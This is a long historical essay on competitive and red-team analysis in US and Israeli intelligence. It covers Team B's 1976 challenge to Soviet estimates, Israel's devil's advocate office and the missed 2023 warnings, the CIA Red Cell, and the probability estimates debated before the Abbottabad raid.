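Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) says the panel was to examine the data behind the estimate and determine "whether a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious, and so more threatening, than the estimators thought. If so, the members were to explain why the estimates had gone wrong. The organisers deliberately picked analysts who took a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did.

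Besides Pipes, the panel included William Van Cleave, a professor who worked on strategic affairs, and Thomas Wolfe of the RAND Corporation. It also had two retired generals, Daniel Graham, who had run the Defense Intelligence Agency, and John Vogt of the Air Force. Its five advisers included Paul Nitze, who had been proposed for Kennan's team in 1953, and Paul Wolfowitz, a young official at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

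The exercise was called competitive analysis, but Team B asked whether a good case could be made for a conclusion, while the estimators asked whether it was more likely than not. Team B's standard was lower, since a good lawyer can make a good case for many false claims. The panel understood this. According to the CIA's minutes, *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), the members agreed on 18 August that their product would be a "lawyer's brief".

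Solarium's teams also wrote briefs, but a separate panel drafted the terms for all of them. In 1976 only Team B had a brief, and the Board, which had started the dispute, took an active part in choosing the team's members.

This affects how much a reader should have learned from the panel's conclusion. Suppose a president thought there was a 30 per cent chance that the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to win a nuclear war. Suppose also that a panel of known pessimists had a 95 per cent chance of concluding this if it were true and a 90 per cent chance if it were false. By Bayes' rule, their report should raise his estimate to 0.3 × 0.95 / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.9), or about 31 per cent. If a more evenly chosen panel had an 80 per cent chance of reaching this conclusion if it were true and a 20 per cent chance if it were false, the same report should raise his estimate to about 63 per cent.

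These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the president could learn very little from the panel's alarm, given how Pipes's team was chosen. He could still learn from the particular facts and arguments in the report if he or his staff could check them.

### How the panel worked

The minutes partly support the charge that the members had made up their minds early. At their first meeting they agreed that the estimate rested on unwarranted assumptions, such as that the Soviet military effort was fundamentally defensive. Pipes promised them a basic library of documents, which the staff ordered after the meeting. However, several members had spent years reading or producing this kind of intelligence.

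Pipes also remarked that the Board had given the panel no fixed definition of its mandate, "and perhaps that's just as well". A week later he gave the members two tasks. The first was to reinterpret the data to see if a different estimate of the threat was possible and, if so, to make the strongest case they could for it. The second was to criticise the methods behind the estimates, and the report gave this a lot of space. An annex went through the estimates from 1962 to 1975, although the Board and the director had agreed that the panel would offer alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate.

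The members disagreed on some points. Graham thought that the Soviet Union was building forces to fight a war and that deterrence was "a fringe benefit". Vogt thought that the Soviet leaders would rather avoid war, but wanted forces so strong that the United States would be reluctant to use nuclear weapons to defend territory. One participant in a joint meeting of the panels, whose name the CIA has blacked out, said that the estimates erred in cycles, with underestimation following overestimation. The report did not follow up this remark, which was probably the wisest in the minutes.

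On another occasion the members discussed whether the Soviet Union might fire missiles on a low, fast path that would shorten American warning time. Vogt asked why it would pass up such an option. Wolfowitz suggested that it was Soviet practice to conceal important capabilities, and Jasper Welch, an Air Force general advising the panel, replied that there was little to gain by hiding this one. Graham said the agencies could reasonably expect to detect any tests. A more mixed panel would have raised objections like Welch's and Graham's more often.

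The panel had twelve weeks, and some members could spare only a day or two a week. It admitted that the time was insufficient and that its report was flawed as a result.

It is also unclear who was supposed to judge the contest. Formally it was Bush, since the estimate was his. But Galvin told Pipes that he expected the Board to discuss the panel's report in December, and by then Ford had lost the election. The Board, which had asked for the challenge, was thus its most attentive audience, and the next president abolished the Board in 1977. No leader questioned both sides and then had to bear the consequences of the answer.

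### What the Senate committee found

The Senate committee examined only the procedure and declined to say whose view of the Soviet Union was correct. It thought outside review of the estimates was legitimate and desirable, and that the three panels had produced quite different results.

It found real give-and-take on the technical panels, and judged that the outsiders had clearly made a constructive contribution. The minutes suggest that the technical questions were not easy. Roland Herbst, who spoke for the panel on missile accuracy, said that accuracy depended on the guidance system, and that no data existed on the quality of the guidance in the SS-18 and SS-19, two of the newest Soviet missiles. Two members of the air defence panel, Charles Lerch and Jim Drake, complained instead that there was too much data to evaluate in the time. But better measurement would settle both questions, so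 each side could see what would change its mind.

The debate on Soviet objectives involved little give-and-take on the broader issues. The committee found that the way the organisers had built the panel predetermined the outcome and made the exercise less useful. It also blamed the agencies for needlessly sending relatively junior specialists to debate prestigious and articulate outsiders, and for monitoring Pipes's panel loosely. The committee objected to casting the agencies as "doves", since the people who drafted the estimate, civilian and military, held a wide range of views.

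The mismatch in seniority is the kind of imbalance Alexander George warned about. A young analyst who knows the data on a particular missile may be right and still look foolish opposite a famous professor or a retired general.

Details leaked to the newspapers several times, notably to the *New York Times* of 26 December 1976, despite the instructions of Bush and Leo Cherne, who had succeeded Anderson as the Board's chairman. The committee said that the accounts were garbled and one-sided, and that the panel had not turned the estimate "around 180 degrees", as one had claimed. Nobody established who was responsible. The panel had discussed publicity on 2 December, but of a lawful kind. Pipes wanted the widest possible audience and raised the idea of unclassified articles, while Wolfowitz worried that selective leaks would distort and discredit the report.

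Leaks do particular harm to an exercise like this. If analysts expect the press to use a losing argument as evidence that they are soft, they have reason to shade their judgments in advance. On the other hand, people outside the government could not easily correct an estimate they could not read.

The committee recommended that outside critiques continue, with panels broadly representative of expert opinion and closer supervision by whoever commissioned them. CIA records show that the panel had also proposed repeating the exercise, perhaps every second year at first, with new members each time. But under its proposal, the outsiders' report would go straight to the president and the secretaries of state and defence, and nobody else could review or revise it first.

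### Three senators disagree

Three members of the committee attached separate views, and they disagreed about what a challenge of this kind is for.

Gary Hart, a Democrat from Colorado, called the exercise little more than camouflage for a political effort to force a bleaker estimate. He argued that the Board thought the estimates deficient because its members disagreed with the conclusions. He also denied that the agencies needed outsiders to provide dissent. The armed services and the State Department took part in every estimate and often used their right to dissent. In 1976 the Defense Department had more people on the A side than either the CIA or the State Department. Hart thought bringing in advocates with known views had intimidated people with more balanced views.

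Hart's account of the Board's motives is plausible, because its members told Ford in August 1975 what the estimate had got wrong, before any rival analysis existed. But having a view in advance doesn't make a critic mistaken, and most people who ask for a second opinion do so because they doubt the first. If the armed services' analysts had been writing hawkish dissents for years, as Hart says, then Ford already had access to much of what Team B would tell him.

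Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democrat from New York, thought the one-sided membership was reasonable. The purpose was to find out why the estimates had misled their readers about the Soviet build-up, so it made sense to ask people who had doubted them. He suggested that a similar exercise in 1962 would have called on sceptics of the "missile gap", the large Soviet lead in missiles that American officials had feared in the late 1950s but that did not exist. He said that any panel which upset the agencies would be accused of bias. He proposed instead judging each line of argument by how well it had predicted and explained events, and thought the estimates of the past dozen years had largely failed that test.

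This is a good defence of using a red team. It is a weaker defence of calling the result an alternative estimate, because a critic chosen to find errors in one direction will not report errors in the other. Moynihan's example shows the difficulty. In 1962 a panel of missile-gap sceptics would have been right about the past, but might then have encouraged the estimators to underrate the large build-up that was about to start.

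Malcolm Wallop, a Republican from Wyoming, attacked the committee's method. He wrote that the quality of an estimate depends above all on its accuracy, so nobody can judge the quality of two opposing arguments without asking which was true. By his account, the estimators first judged that the Soviet Union would not try to match the number of American missiles, then that it would not exceed that number by much, and then that it would not seek decisive superiority. He accepted that views within the agencies varied, but said that until recently the estimates had confined dissent to "little footnotes".

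The committee could reasonably criticise parts of the contest, such as sending junior analysts to face senior outsiders, without knowing the truth about Soviet aims. But Wallop was right that it could not tell whether the contest had improved the estimate. Nobody in Washington could have settled that in 1978, though it became easier after the Soviet Union collapsed.

### The estimators' record

Team B and Wallop had a strong case about the 1960s. The panel quoted a 1964 estimate that there was no reason to believe the Soviet Union wanted to match the United States in intercontinental missiles. The Soviet Union later matched the United States and then passed it.

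The director's staff reviewed Team B's criticisms in February 1977. Their draft, the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), conceded a good deal.

| Team B's charge against the estimates | What the director's staff concluded |
|---|---|
| They neglected "soft" evidence, such as Soviet military writings | Largely true of the late 1960s, and the recovery since then had been slow |
| They assumed that Soviet leaders thought like Americans ("mirror-imaging") | True of missile forces and partly true of civil defence and military spending, but not of submarine-hunting or energy weapons |
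| They looked at each weapon in isolation | True, partly because their readers wanted a separate estimate on each force |
| They compared US and Soviet strength without analysis to back it up | True of about half the comparisons in several recent estimates |
| They shaded judgments to suit policies such as détente | Not accepted; the errors came from the analysis |

The staff had an interest in defending the director's product, so their admissions deserve more weight than their denials. They explained that the estimators had reasons to expect the missile build-up of the 1960s to stop, such as the age of the designs in production, but had little evidence about the limits of the Soviet arms industry. They also said that the estimators had wrongly assumed Soviet leaders were content with the ability to retaliate. Soviet planners had considered that idea under Khrushchev and dropped it in the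 mid-1960s.

The staff were much harder on Team B's alternative. The hope had been that the panel would use the same data to build a well-documented case for its darker view, but the staff thought the view was "asserted, not documented".

Before the 1960s, estimators had overestimated Soviet forces, as in the "bomber gap" and the later missile gap. Some forecasts in the 1960s were also too high. Team B itself noted that the estimators had expected new medium-range missiles sooner than they came, and that one, the SS-14, never appeared in the substantial numbers forecast in 1969. The panel nevertheless concluded that the estimates "tended consistently to underestimate" the Soviet effort.

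The estimates had started to change before Team B met. Its members acknowledged that the drafters had taken what the panel considered a more realistic view over the previous two years, and that the 1975 estimate had raised the question of whether the Soviet Union wanted nuclear superiority. The director's staff also found that the estimates had shifted slowly in response to evidence. It is therefore hard to know how much Team B contributed to the gloomier tone of later estimates.

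That tone proved too gloomy. In a 2003 essay, Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA estimator and diplomat, reported that an internal CIA review in 1989 had found that the estimates from 1974 to 1986 repeatedly overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its nuclear forces. Team B therefore set out to correct an underestimate just as the agencies were beginning to overestimate. Both teams made such errors, though Team B's were larger.

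### Team B's own predictions

Few of the panel's claims about weapons have proved correct. The easiest to check concerns the Backfire, a new bomber that the Soviet Union said was for use in Europe and Asia. The panel expected "perhaps 500 aircraft off the line by early 1984". It counted a little over 20 in service in 1976, so its forecast required building nearly 70 a year. Anne Hessing Cahn, a former arms control official who wrote a history of the exercise, gave the actual number in 1984 as 235, which implies about 30 a year. In 1979 Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, had assured President Carter that production would not go above that rate.

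The panel also argued that the Backfire bomber was probably meant to reach the United States. The agencies disagreed about its combat radius without refuelling, which the CIA's latest figure put at around 2,000 nautical miles and the majority's at about 2,800. Team B thought the dispute did not matter because every Backfire observed could refuel in the air. Its report fairly listed the evidence against an intercontinental role, including the lack of a large tanker fleet, the short training flights and the choice of bases. It set this evidence aside, partly on the grounds that the Soviet Union was also building a smaller bomber for European targets and would not need so many of both. The Soviet Union later removed the Backfire's refuelling probes and never built enough tankers to send large numbers of the bombers across the Arctic.

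The reasoning about submarines was worse. American missile submarines were the part of the US nuclear force most likely to survive an attack, and the estimators had concluded that the Soviet Union had little prospect of finding and tracking them in the open ocean within ten years. Team B pointed to heavy Soviet research into detecting submarines by means other than sound. It had no evidence of a working system, and wrote that "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand". It suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed some such systems.

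If both finding a weapon and failing to find one raise the estimated threat, no evidence can lower it. The panel's more defensible argument was that the Navy kept much of the relevant evidence to itself, that Americans understood the technology poorly, and that the chance of a Soviet success was not zero. It asked for a neutral scientific review. The Soviet navy did fit some attack submarines with wake-detecting sensors, but these never enabled it to track American missile submarines across the ocean. The estimators' forecast was correct, though too confident for the evidence they had.

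Team B treated proposed laser and particle-beam weapons in much the same way. It described Soviet missile defense efforts as "of a magnitude that it is difficult to overestimate", and took the spending as a sign that Soviet scientists expected to succeed. In 1989 the Soviet government let a group of American scientists and members of Congress visit its laser site at Sary Shagan, in Kazakhstan, which US officials had described as a possible threat to satellites. The visitors found lasers far too weak to threaten satellites. The Soviet spending was real, but governments, including that of the United States, often spend heavily on weapons that never work.

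On civil defence, the panel saw no reason to think that the Soviet Union would fail to hold its casualties in a nuclear war to an acceptable level. It cited a Soviet manual that put possible losses at 5 to 8 per cent of the urban population. The agencies then studied the subject properly, as Team B had asked, and reported in 1978 that the programme was indeed larger than they had thought. They also concluded that Soviet casualties would exceed 100 million with little warning and would still be in the tens of millions after a week of evacuation, and that civil defence would not embolden the leadership to risk a war. The challenge probably did some good here by drawing attention to a neglected question, even though the panel's answer was wrong.

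Even the technical panels, which the committee praised, have a mixed record. Herbst's group believed that Soviet guidance instruments were better than the estimators allowed. In the mid-1980s US intelligence lowered its estimate of the SS-19's accuracy, and in 2008 the physicist Pavel Podvig, using a Soviet official's papers, argued that American analysts had greatly overestimated the accuracy of the new Soviet missiles of the 1970s. A courteous, well-informed exchange between experts can still make an estimate worse, especially when neither side has the crucial data.

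### What the Soviet leaders wanted

The hardest claim to assess is the one about Soviet objectives, which gave the panel its name. Team B held that Soviet leaders thought a nuclear war could be fought and won, were determined to get as much superiority as they could, and might believe it was achievable. It warned of a threat that could peak in 1980 to 1983. It also said that within ten years the Soviet Union might expect to have enough superiority to mount direct military challenges to vital Western interests.

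Team B was partly right. Soviet doctrine did not treat mutual vulnerability as desirable, and the Soviet armed forces planned and trained to fight a nuclear war. Team B was justified in saying that the estimators should have read Soviet military writing more carefully.

But a general staff's plans are not always what the political leaders want. *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985* (1995), a study by John Hines and colleagues under a Pentagon contract, drew on interviews with former Soviet officers and officials in the early 1990s. It concluded that American analysts had tended to overestimate Soviet aggressiveness and to underestimate how far the prospect of nuclear war deterred the leadership. One General Staff planner, Andrian Danilevich, described a 1972 exercise in which staff briefed Brezhnev on the likely effects of an American first strike and then asked him to press a button that would launch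 three missiles with dummy warheads. He said Brezhnev trembled and asked his defence minister more than once whether it was really only an exercise. Interviews after a defeat are imperfect evidence, since former officers may prefer to remember themselves as peaceful, but Danilevich had little reason to make Brezhnev look frightened.

Later evidence also suggests that Team B overestimated the Soviet threat. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, which shows that Team B was not foolish to expect it to use force, but it made no direct military challenge to the Western alliance in the years of supposed danger. In 1983 the CIA told Congress that Soviet military spending had grown by only about 2 per cent a year since 1976 and that weapons purchases had barely grown. Team B had said that civilian needs did not effectively constrain Soviet strategic forces and were unlikely to in the foreseeable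 future.

The panel's evidence on that point shows how easily people can read a new fact as support for what they already believe. In 1976 the agencies roughly doubled their estimate of Soviet defence spending, and Team B read this as proof of the military's overwhelming priority. But the estimate rose mainly because the agencies had found that Soviet weapons cost more to make than they had thought, not because they had found twice as many tanks and missiles. The higher costs suggested that the arms industry was inefficient and the burden on the economy heavier. An analyst who started from the opposite view could have used the same figure to predict that the build-up would slow down.

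Garthoff judged that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the estimate proved wrong. This is too harsh if it includes the criticisms of method, several of which the director's staff accepted. Others still think the panel was right. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, reprinted parts of Team B's report in 2025 and credited it with exposing failings, such as mirror-imaging, that still affect US assessments of adversaries.

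Mirror-imaging is a real failing, but an analyst who notices it learns only that his picture of the adversary may be wrong, not in which direction. Pipes's panel moved from "they are not like us" to "they are more dangerous than we think", a conclusion that needed its own evidence. This weakness would have been easier to see if a leader had asked the panel for the probability that the Soviet Union would mount a direct challenge by 1986, and for the observations that would lower it. She might also have wanted another outside panel to see whether there was a good case that Soviet aims were less ambitious than the estimators believed.

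### Iraq, 2002

In 2002 the officials who wanted a particular answer also ran the challenge. Wolfowitz was by then deputy secretary of defence, and at his direction staff under Douglas Feith, the Pentagon's head of policy, reworked the agencies' reporting on Iraq and al-Qaida. They found a "mature symbiotic relationship" where the agencies saw scattered contacts, and that summer they briefed the defence secretary, the CIA's director, George Tenet, and senior White House staff. The version for Tenet left out a slide criticising his agencies' methods, so they had no chance to answer it. In *Review of the Pre-Iraqi War Activities of the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy* (2007), the Pentagon's inspector general found the work lawful and authorised but inappropriate, because the staff had in effect produced intelligence assessments without clearly showing senior officials where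 these departed from the agencies' consensus. Feith replied, correctly, that policy officials are entitled to question intelligence. The agencies were themselves badly wrong about Iraq's weapons, but in 2004 the 9/11 Commission found no evidence of a "collaborative operational relationship" between Iraq and al-Qaida. Team B had at least stated at the front of its report that its views were not those of the intelligence agencies, and had defended them to the estimators face to face.

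## Red teams inside intelligence agencies

In 1976 and 2002, people who already disliked the intelligence agencies' conclusions chose the challengers. An agency can avoid this by keeping critics on its own staff, so that the challenge does not depend on who is unhappy with its work at the time. The main risk is that everyone at the agency gets used to the critics.

The use of red teams inside intelligence agencies owes a lot to the failure of Israeli and American analysts in 1973, when both judged war unlikely before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October. The Israelis relied on a belief they later called the *conceptzia*, that Egypt would not fight without enough air power to cover its army. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) explains that Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, did not need to defeat Israel,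 because he only wanted to make the stalemate damaging enough that Israel would negotiate over Sinai. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973* (Marchio, 2023) reprints a CIA bulletin from the day of the attack, in which analysts argued that a military initiative made little sense for Egypt.

Israel then appointed an official dissenter. The American agencies studied a similar proposal for more than a year and dropped it.

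### The Israeli office

The Israeli office belongs to Aman, the military intelligence directorate, which writes the country's main intelligence assessment. The office's nickname, Ipcha Mistabra, is Aramaic for something like "the opposite is more likely". Hanauer and Connell credit the Agranat Commission, the official inquiry into the 1973 surprise attack, with recommending the office.

Israeli military intelligence (Aman) has a devil's advocate office, which criticises the papers Aman's analysts produce and writes its own papers arguing against them (Kuperwasser, 2007, *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms*). Its papers go straight to the director of military intelligence and all the major decision-makers, so the analysts being criticised cannot hold them back. The office can also choose its own subjects, and it writes papers on sudden turns for the worse even when the defence establishment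 thinks them unlikely. Kuperwasser does not mention any power to change the official assessment.

Kuperwasser ran Aman's research division until 2006, which made him the office's main target. He writes that its staff were experienced, creative officers whom the analysts respected, and that people took the office's conclusions seriously. He was well placed to know, but he was also describing how well his own division took criticism.

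Kuperwasser describes a second safeguard. Any analyst may write a "different opinion" memo against his own department's conclusions, and senior officers do not hold it against him. Analysts seldom use this right. Kuperwasser suggests that the official assessment may already include their views. That is possible, but junior officers in an army may also feel unsafe contradicting their superiors in writing. Hanauer and Connell found that Aman's hierarchy stifled dissent, especially from women.

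Three Israeli intelligence specialists, David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza, published a history of the office in 2023, with access to internal documents. Kobi Michael reviewed it in *Intelligence Supervision*, from the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv. The history describes five decades of ups and downs that followed the attitudes of successive directors. The office was more effective when the director trusted its head. Attempts to set up something similar in the Mossad and Shin Bet, the foreign and domestic services, largely failed, and one recent director of Aman turned the office into a civilian body. Former officials of the office also wrote about surprises that occurred while it existed, including the cruise missile that Hezbollah turned out to have in the 2006 war and the Arab Spring.

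### The warnings of September 2023

By 2023 the office had shrunk to one civilian and a few reservists, but its head warned four times that Hamas, which ruled Gaza, would soon start a confrontation with Israel. He sent notes on 21 and 26 September, and repeated the warning at the intelligence branch's annual assessment meeting on the 26th and in a debate before the head of military intelligence the next day. Hamas attacked ten days later and killed about 1,200 people.

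This account comes from a letter he wrote that December. Channel 12 quoted it, and The Times of Israel summarised it in English in *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. He had an interest in showing that he had done his job, but he gave dates and said the notes had gone to all the decision-makers in the army and the government, so his superiors could easily have checked his claims.

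He argued that Hamas had a motive to cause disruption soon, because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival in the West Bank, was showing signs of recovery. This was a good argument, but a general couldn't tell from it what to prepare for. The headline of a Hebrew report that Hanauer and Connell cite quotes him as having imagined "terrorist attacks and kidnapping attempts". A reader who believed all of this might still have expected something much smaller than thousands of fighters crossing the border.

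Others in the same directorate had evidence of what Hamas could do. Aman had obtained a detailed Hamas plan, code-named Jericho Wall, for a large assault, and senior officers had dismissed it as aspirational. Border sentries had reported men studying the fence with maps, at first once or twice a week and later almost constantly. Shortly before the attack, a sergeant in Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit, warned senior officers that Hamas had practised the plan and could carry it out on command. A lieutenant colonel answered one of her warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me."

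The motive, the plan and the rehearsals would have made a much stronger case together than any of them did alone. Nothing public shows that the office combined them. The sergeant had the evidence but could not reach the leaders, and the office that could reach them may not have had it. One civilian and a few reservists could not have read everything that Aman collected. The Israeli history had raised this concern, since the material was growing much faster than the office's ability to review it.

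Hanauer and Connell doubt that a bigger staff would have helped, because the leaders were unwilling to be persuaded. The record mostly supports them. According to Ynetnews, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had told the army three months earlier to concentrate on Iran, Hezbollah and the West Bank. Hanauer and Connell report that only three people in the army's Gaza Division were still studying Hamas's ground forces. Officials would have had to reverse their own recent decisions to accept the warning.

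But the leaders did not have to accept the warning. They seem to have treated it as a claim about what Hamas wanted, which they could believe or reject, when they could have asked how likely an attack had to be to justify some small precautions. Lieutenant Colonel Meir Ohayon, whose battalion was among the first to respond, later said that one hour's notice would have let him put the local security squads on alert and block the roads. SpaceWar reported that an expert committee found the army had held excellent intelligence and had not raised its readiness despite the warning. Even if the leaders had put the chance of an attack at only 5 per cent, an extra alert on a holiday weekend would probably have been justified.

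The army's own inquiry found at least ten warning signs over two years and criticised the intelligence division for not challenging its assumptions, even though it had kept an office for that purpose since the 1970s. One possible reason is that analysts felt less need to question an assessment when that was somebody else's job. Sternberg and his co-authors take the opposite view, that a habit of criticism cannot exist without an institution to support it. The events of 2023 do not settle the matter, but they show that having such an institution does not ensure that analysts question their assumptions.

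In the early hours of 7 October, after overnight alerts from the border, the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, ordered Aman to re-examine its information and question the belief that Hamas did not want war. Hanauer and Connell call this the first known request of its kind from a senior leader. The office had been sending out such reviews for two weeks without being asked.

### Why the American agencies hesitated

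William Colby, who had become CIA director a month before the 1973 war, told Henry Kissinger that the agencies must somehow build an automatic challenge into their analysis. In January 1974 Daniel Graham, who ran the staff that coordinated the agencies and later joined Pipes's panel, had one of his people play devil's advocate at a meeting of China specialists. He liked the result and asked how to make the role permanent.

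Graham's staff spent most of 1974 on the question, mainly interviewing people who ran or had run the agencies' analysis. Most of those interviewed opposed a permanent devil's advocate. Some thought that a dissenter whom everyone knew to be playing a part would drift towards increasingly extreme positions. Others asked what a policymaker could do with the result, since a dissent that the agencies had no reason to think was right would only worry the president. George Carver, who later settled the ground rules for Team B, wrote in a memo called "Devilish Advocacy" that majorities are sometimes wrong but that it would be rash to assume they always are.

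These objections are reasonable, although they came from the managers whose work the devil's advocate would have attacked. The staff noticed this too, and reported that the managers were most willing to accept the options least likely to have real impact.

Richard Shryock, who led the staff's reviews of past failures, thought the managers had misunderstood the purpose of a devil's advocate. He believed the advocate should help analysts notice what they had overlooked, and did not need to present dissenting views to the customer. The advocate would not need to know more than the analysts, because his value would come from not sharing their preconceptions and not reading all the daily intelligence.

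This choice matters for a leader who cannot check her advisers' work. Under Shryock's plan she would get better advice but would not see the argument behind it, whereas under the Israeli system she sees the argument and has to judge it herself.

In February 1975 Graham's successor, Samuel Wilson, proposed a compromise in which the agencies would appoint a devil's advocate only for papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial, or likely to do serious damage if wrong. Marchio found no record that Colby ever decided on the proposal. A CIA study two years later described one use of devil's advocacy on a National Intelligence Estimate as very useful, and several people interviewed for it wanted to save the technique for important subjects with real uncertainty.

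### The Red Cell

Two days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, CIA director George Tenet told his head of analysis to create a "red cell" that would think unconventionally about any relevant subject. The cell began work within days. Its instructions were to take a "pronounced 'out of the box' approach" and to write papers that would provoke thought rather than offer an authoritative assessment.

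Most of the Red Cell's work is secret, but a few papers are public. In them, it explores a possibility that the ordinary analysts have not, or looks at a problem through another party's eyes, and briefly works out what would follow. Tenet recalls in his memoirs an early paper on what Osama bin Laden might be thinking in his cave. In February 2010 the Red Cell considered what would happen if foreigners came to see the United States as an "exporter of terrorism". That March it considered what would happen if French and German voters stopped being apathetic about the war in Afghanistan, and suggested that Afghan women could make the case for the war to them. WikiLeaks published both 2010 papers later that year.

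The Israeli office challenges a particular assessment, so a reader can ask which of the two is right, whereas the Red Cell mostly describes things that could happen without claiming that they will. This makes it easier for the Red Cell to write about unlikely events but harder for readers to know when to act on its papers. The 2010 paper on Europe also went beyond analysis by advising on how to keep allied voters supportive.

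The subjects suggest the papers were for policy officials as well as analysts. In March 2003 the Red Cell wrote at least two papers about Saddam Hussein going into exile, and the second is dated the day after President Bush gave him 48 hours to leave Iraq. The earlier paper was number 107, so if the Red Cell numbered its reports in sequence, it had written about six a month since September 2001. That is a lot for officials to read on top of everything else the agencies send them.

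It is hard to find evidence that these papers changed any decisions. Saddam did not leave, and the invasion went ahead. Marchio, a former official writing in the CIA's own journal, calls the Red Cell a success but does not name a decision that it influenced. The Red Cell was already a year old when the agencies wrote their badly mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons in October 2002, so having such a unit did not prevent the error. It is not publicly known whether its members questioned the estimate and failed to persuade anyone.

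Even if the Red Cell were useful, the record might look much the same, because an official who reads a strange paper and then asks a better question in a meeting leaves no trace of the paper's influence. But people can also enjoy such a paper and then forget it. In 1970 the CIA's director sent Kissinger a new kind of paper on Soviet weapons, intended for President Nixon. Kissinger called it "an interesting change of pace" and never passed it on.

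### What the 2004 law required

The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 created the post of Director of National Intelligence. It made the director responsible for seeing that the agencies, "as appropriate", subject the information and conclusions in their products to alternative analysis, "commonly referred to as 'red team analysis'". A 2007 directive made this a standard for analysts to apply "where appropriate".

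In 2005 the commission on the Iraq intelligence failure called for a formal system of competitive and openly contrarian analysis, by groups that "must be licensed to be troublesome". It added that these groups should not simply take a harder line than everyone else, which it considered the flaw in Team B.

The law probably made alternative analysis more common. But it is easier to check whether a paper contains an alternative explanation than whether its writer took that explanation seriously. The words "as appropriate" also let the people whose conclusions are in question decide whether to do the analysis.

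Hanauer and Connell want Israel to follow the American example by training its analysts in structured techniques such as red-teaming and working backwards from an imagined disaster. They cite RAND research that found American reports using such techniques covered a wider range of outcomes. Covering more outcomes does not necessarily make a report more accurate, though, and Marchio counts the Arab Spring and Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 among the surprises that came after the American reforms. In 2011 the director of national intelligence abolished the post of national intelligence officer for warning, on the grounds that every analyst is responsible for warning. Hanauer and Connell say that analysts receive little or no training in warning.

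### The compound in Abbottabad

In 2010 the CIA followed a courier to a walled compound in the Pakistani town of Abbottabad and began to suspect he was sheltering bin Laden there. A tall man sometimes walked in the courtyard, but nobody could identify him. By the spring of 2011 President Obama had to choose between sending special forces, bombing the compound and waiting.

Mark Bowden's *The Finish* and Peter Bergen's *Manhunt*, both published in 2012 and based on interviews with participants, are the best-known accounts of the debate. They describe people who had read much the same evidence but gave very different probability estimates.

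| Who | Probability that bin Laden was there |
|---|---|
| The CIA officer leading the search | About 95 per cent |
| Most of the senior CIA analysts who reviewed the case | About 80 per cent |
| Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director | About 60 per cent |
| The lowest estimate in a last-minute red team | About 40 per cent |

Some reports say the lowest estimate in the wider discussion was a 30 per cent chance that bin Laden was in the compound. Morell later gave a convincing explanation for the spread. The officers with high estimates had spent years successfully hunting members of al-Qaida, while those with low estimates remembered the intelligence failure over Iraqi weapons. He told Obama that the circumstantial case for Iraqi weapons had been stronger than the case for bin Laden being in the compound.

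Michael Leiter, who ran the National Counterterrorism Center, proposed the red team. In the last week of April he gave the evidence to a few analysts who had not worked on the case, and they looked for other explanations of the activity in the compound. He reported their doubts to the president, but added that even a 40 per cent chance that bin Laden was there was far better than anyone had managed in ten years. Obama ordered the raid on 29 April, and special forces killed bin Laden there a few days later.

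Obama told the meeting that the odds were basically fifty-fifty, and later complained to Bowden about probabilities that "disguised uncertainty" instead of giving him useful information.

In *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2015), the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser use this episode to argue that a leader can always reduce a range of probabilities to a single number without losing anything that matters to the immediate decision. Suppose the raid gains V if bin Laden is there and loses C if he is not. If the probability that he is there is p, the raid is worth pV − (1 − p)C on average. If Obama trusts two analysts equally, and one estimates 40 per cent and the other 80, the raid's average value is halfway between 0.4V − 0.6C and 0.8V − 0.2C. That is 0.6V − 0.4C, the same as for a single estimate of 60 per cent.

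On this reasoning "fifty-fifty" was probably too low. The simple average of the four figures in the table is about 69 per cent, and most of the CIA's reviewers were near 80. Obama might have had good reason to mark the estimates down, given how confident the agencies had been about Iraq. But people also say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they don't know, and a president who does this will treat a 30 per cent chance and a 70 per cent chance alike. This did no harm here, because he thought the raid was worth trying even at 50 per cent.

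Averaging is sensible only when the advisers have seen the same evidence. Suppose Obama started with even odds that bin Laden was at Abbottabad, and two analysts each reached 80 per cent, one from a photograph and the other from an unrelated phone call. Each piece of evidence alone would make the odds four to one, and together they would make them sixteen to one, or about 94 per cent. The actual analysts were mostly arguing over one file, so their agreement could not raise the odds in this way. A leader therefore needs to know why her advisers agree or disagree, as well as their estimates.

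The spread of estimates can also matter if the leader has time to learn more. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest that analysts' stated confidence should indicate how far their estimate might move with new information. The CIA had backed a vaccination drive in Abbottabad to get DNA from the household, apparently without success. If another attempt had been likely to settle the question within a month, Obama would have had a strong reason to wait. If no new information was coming, waiting would only have increased the risk of a leak. Obama could not tell which was true from a range of 40 to 95 per cent.

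Leiter's red team did not change the decision. It mainly showed that the case looked reasonable to people who had no stake in it, although they had only a few days to review it. Bin Laden was in the compound, so the 95 per cent estimate looks best in hindsight, but we cannot tell from one event whether the officer who gave it was a better judge than the red team. The same scepticism would have been very valuable in October 2002.

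### Red teams at every level of command

In *Maximize Your Returns*, Oren (2026), a lieutenant colonel, argues that the US Army should put trained red-team members in every division, brigade and battalion, down to units of about 600 soldiers. Oren wants them to help with planning from the start, not only to play the enemy in a war game near the end.

The army, by contrast, has been cutting back on red teams. It opened a red-team school at Fort Leavenworth in 2004 and cut its funding in 2021 to spend the $2.5 million on other things. In September 2024 Oren found 235 red-team positions listed in the whole army, including the National Guard and the Reserve. The army's main planning manual mentions red teams ten times in more than 400 pages, while the Marine Corps manual mentions them 61 times.

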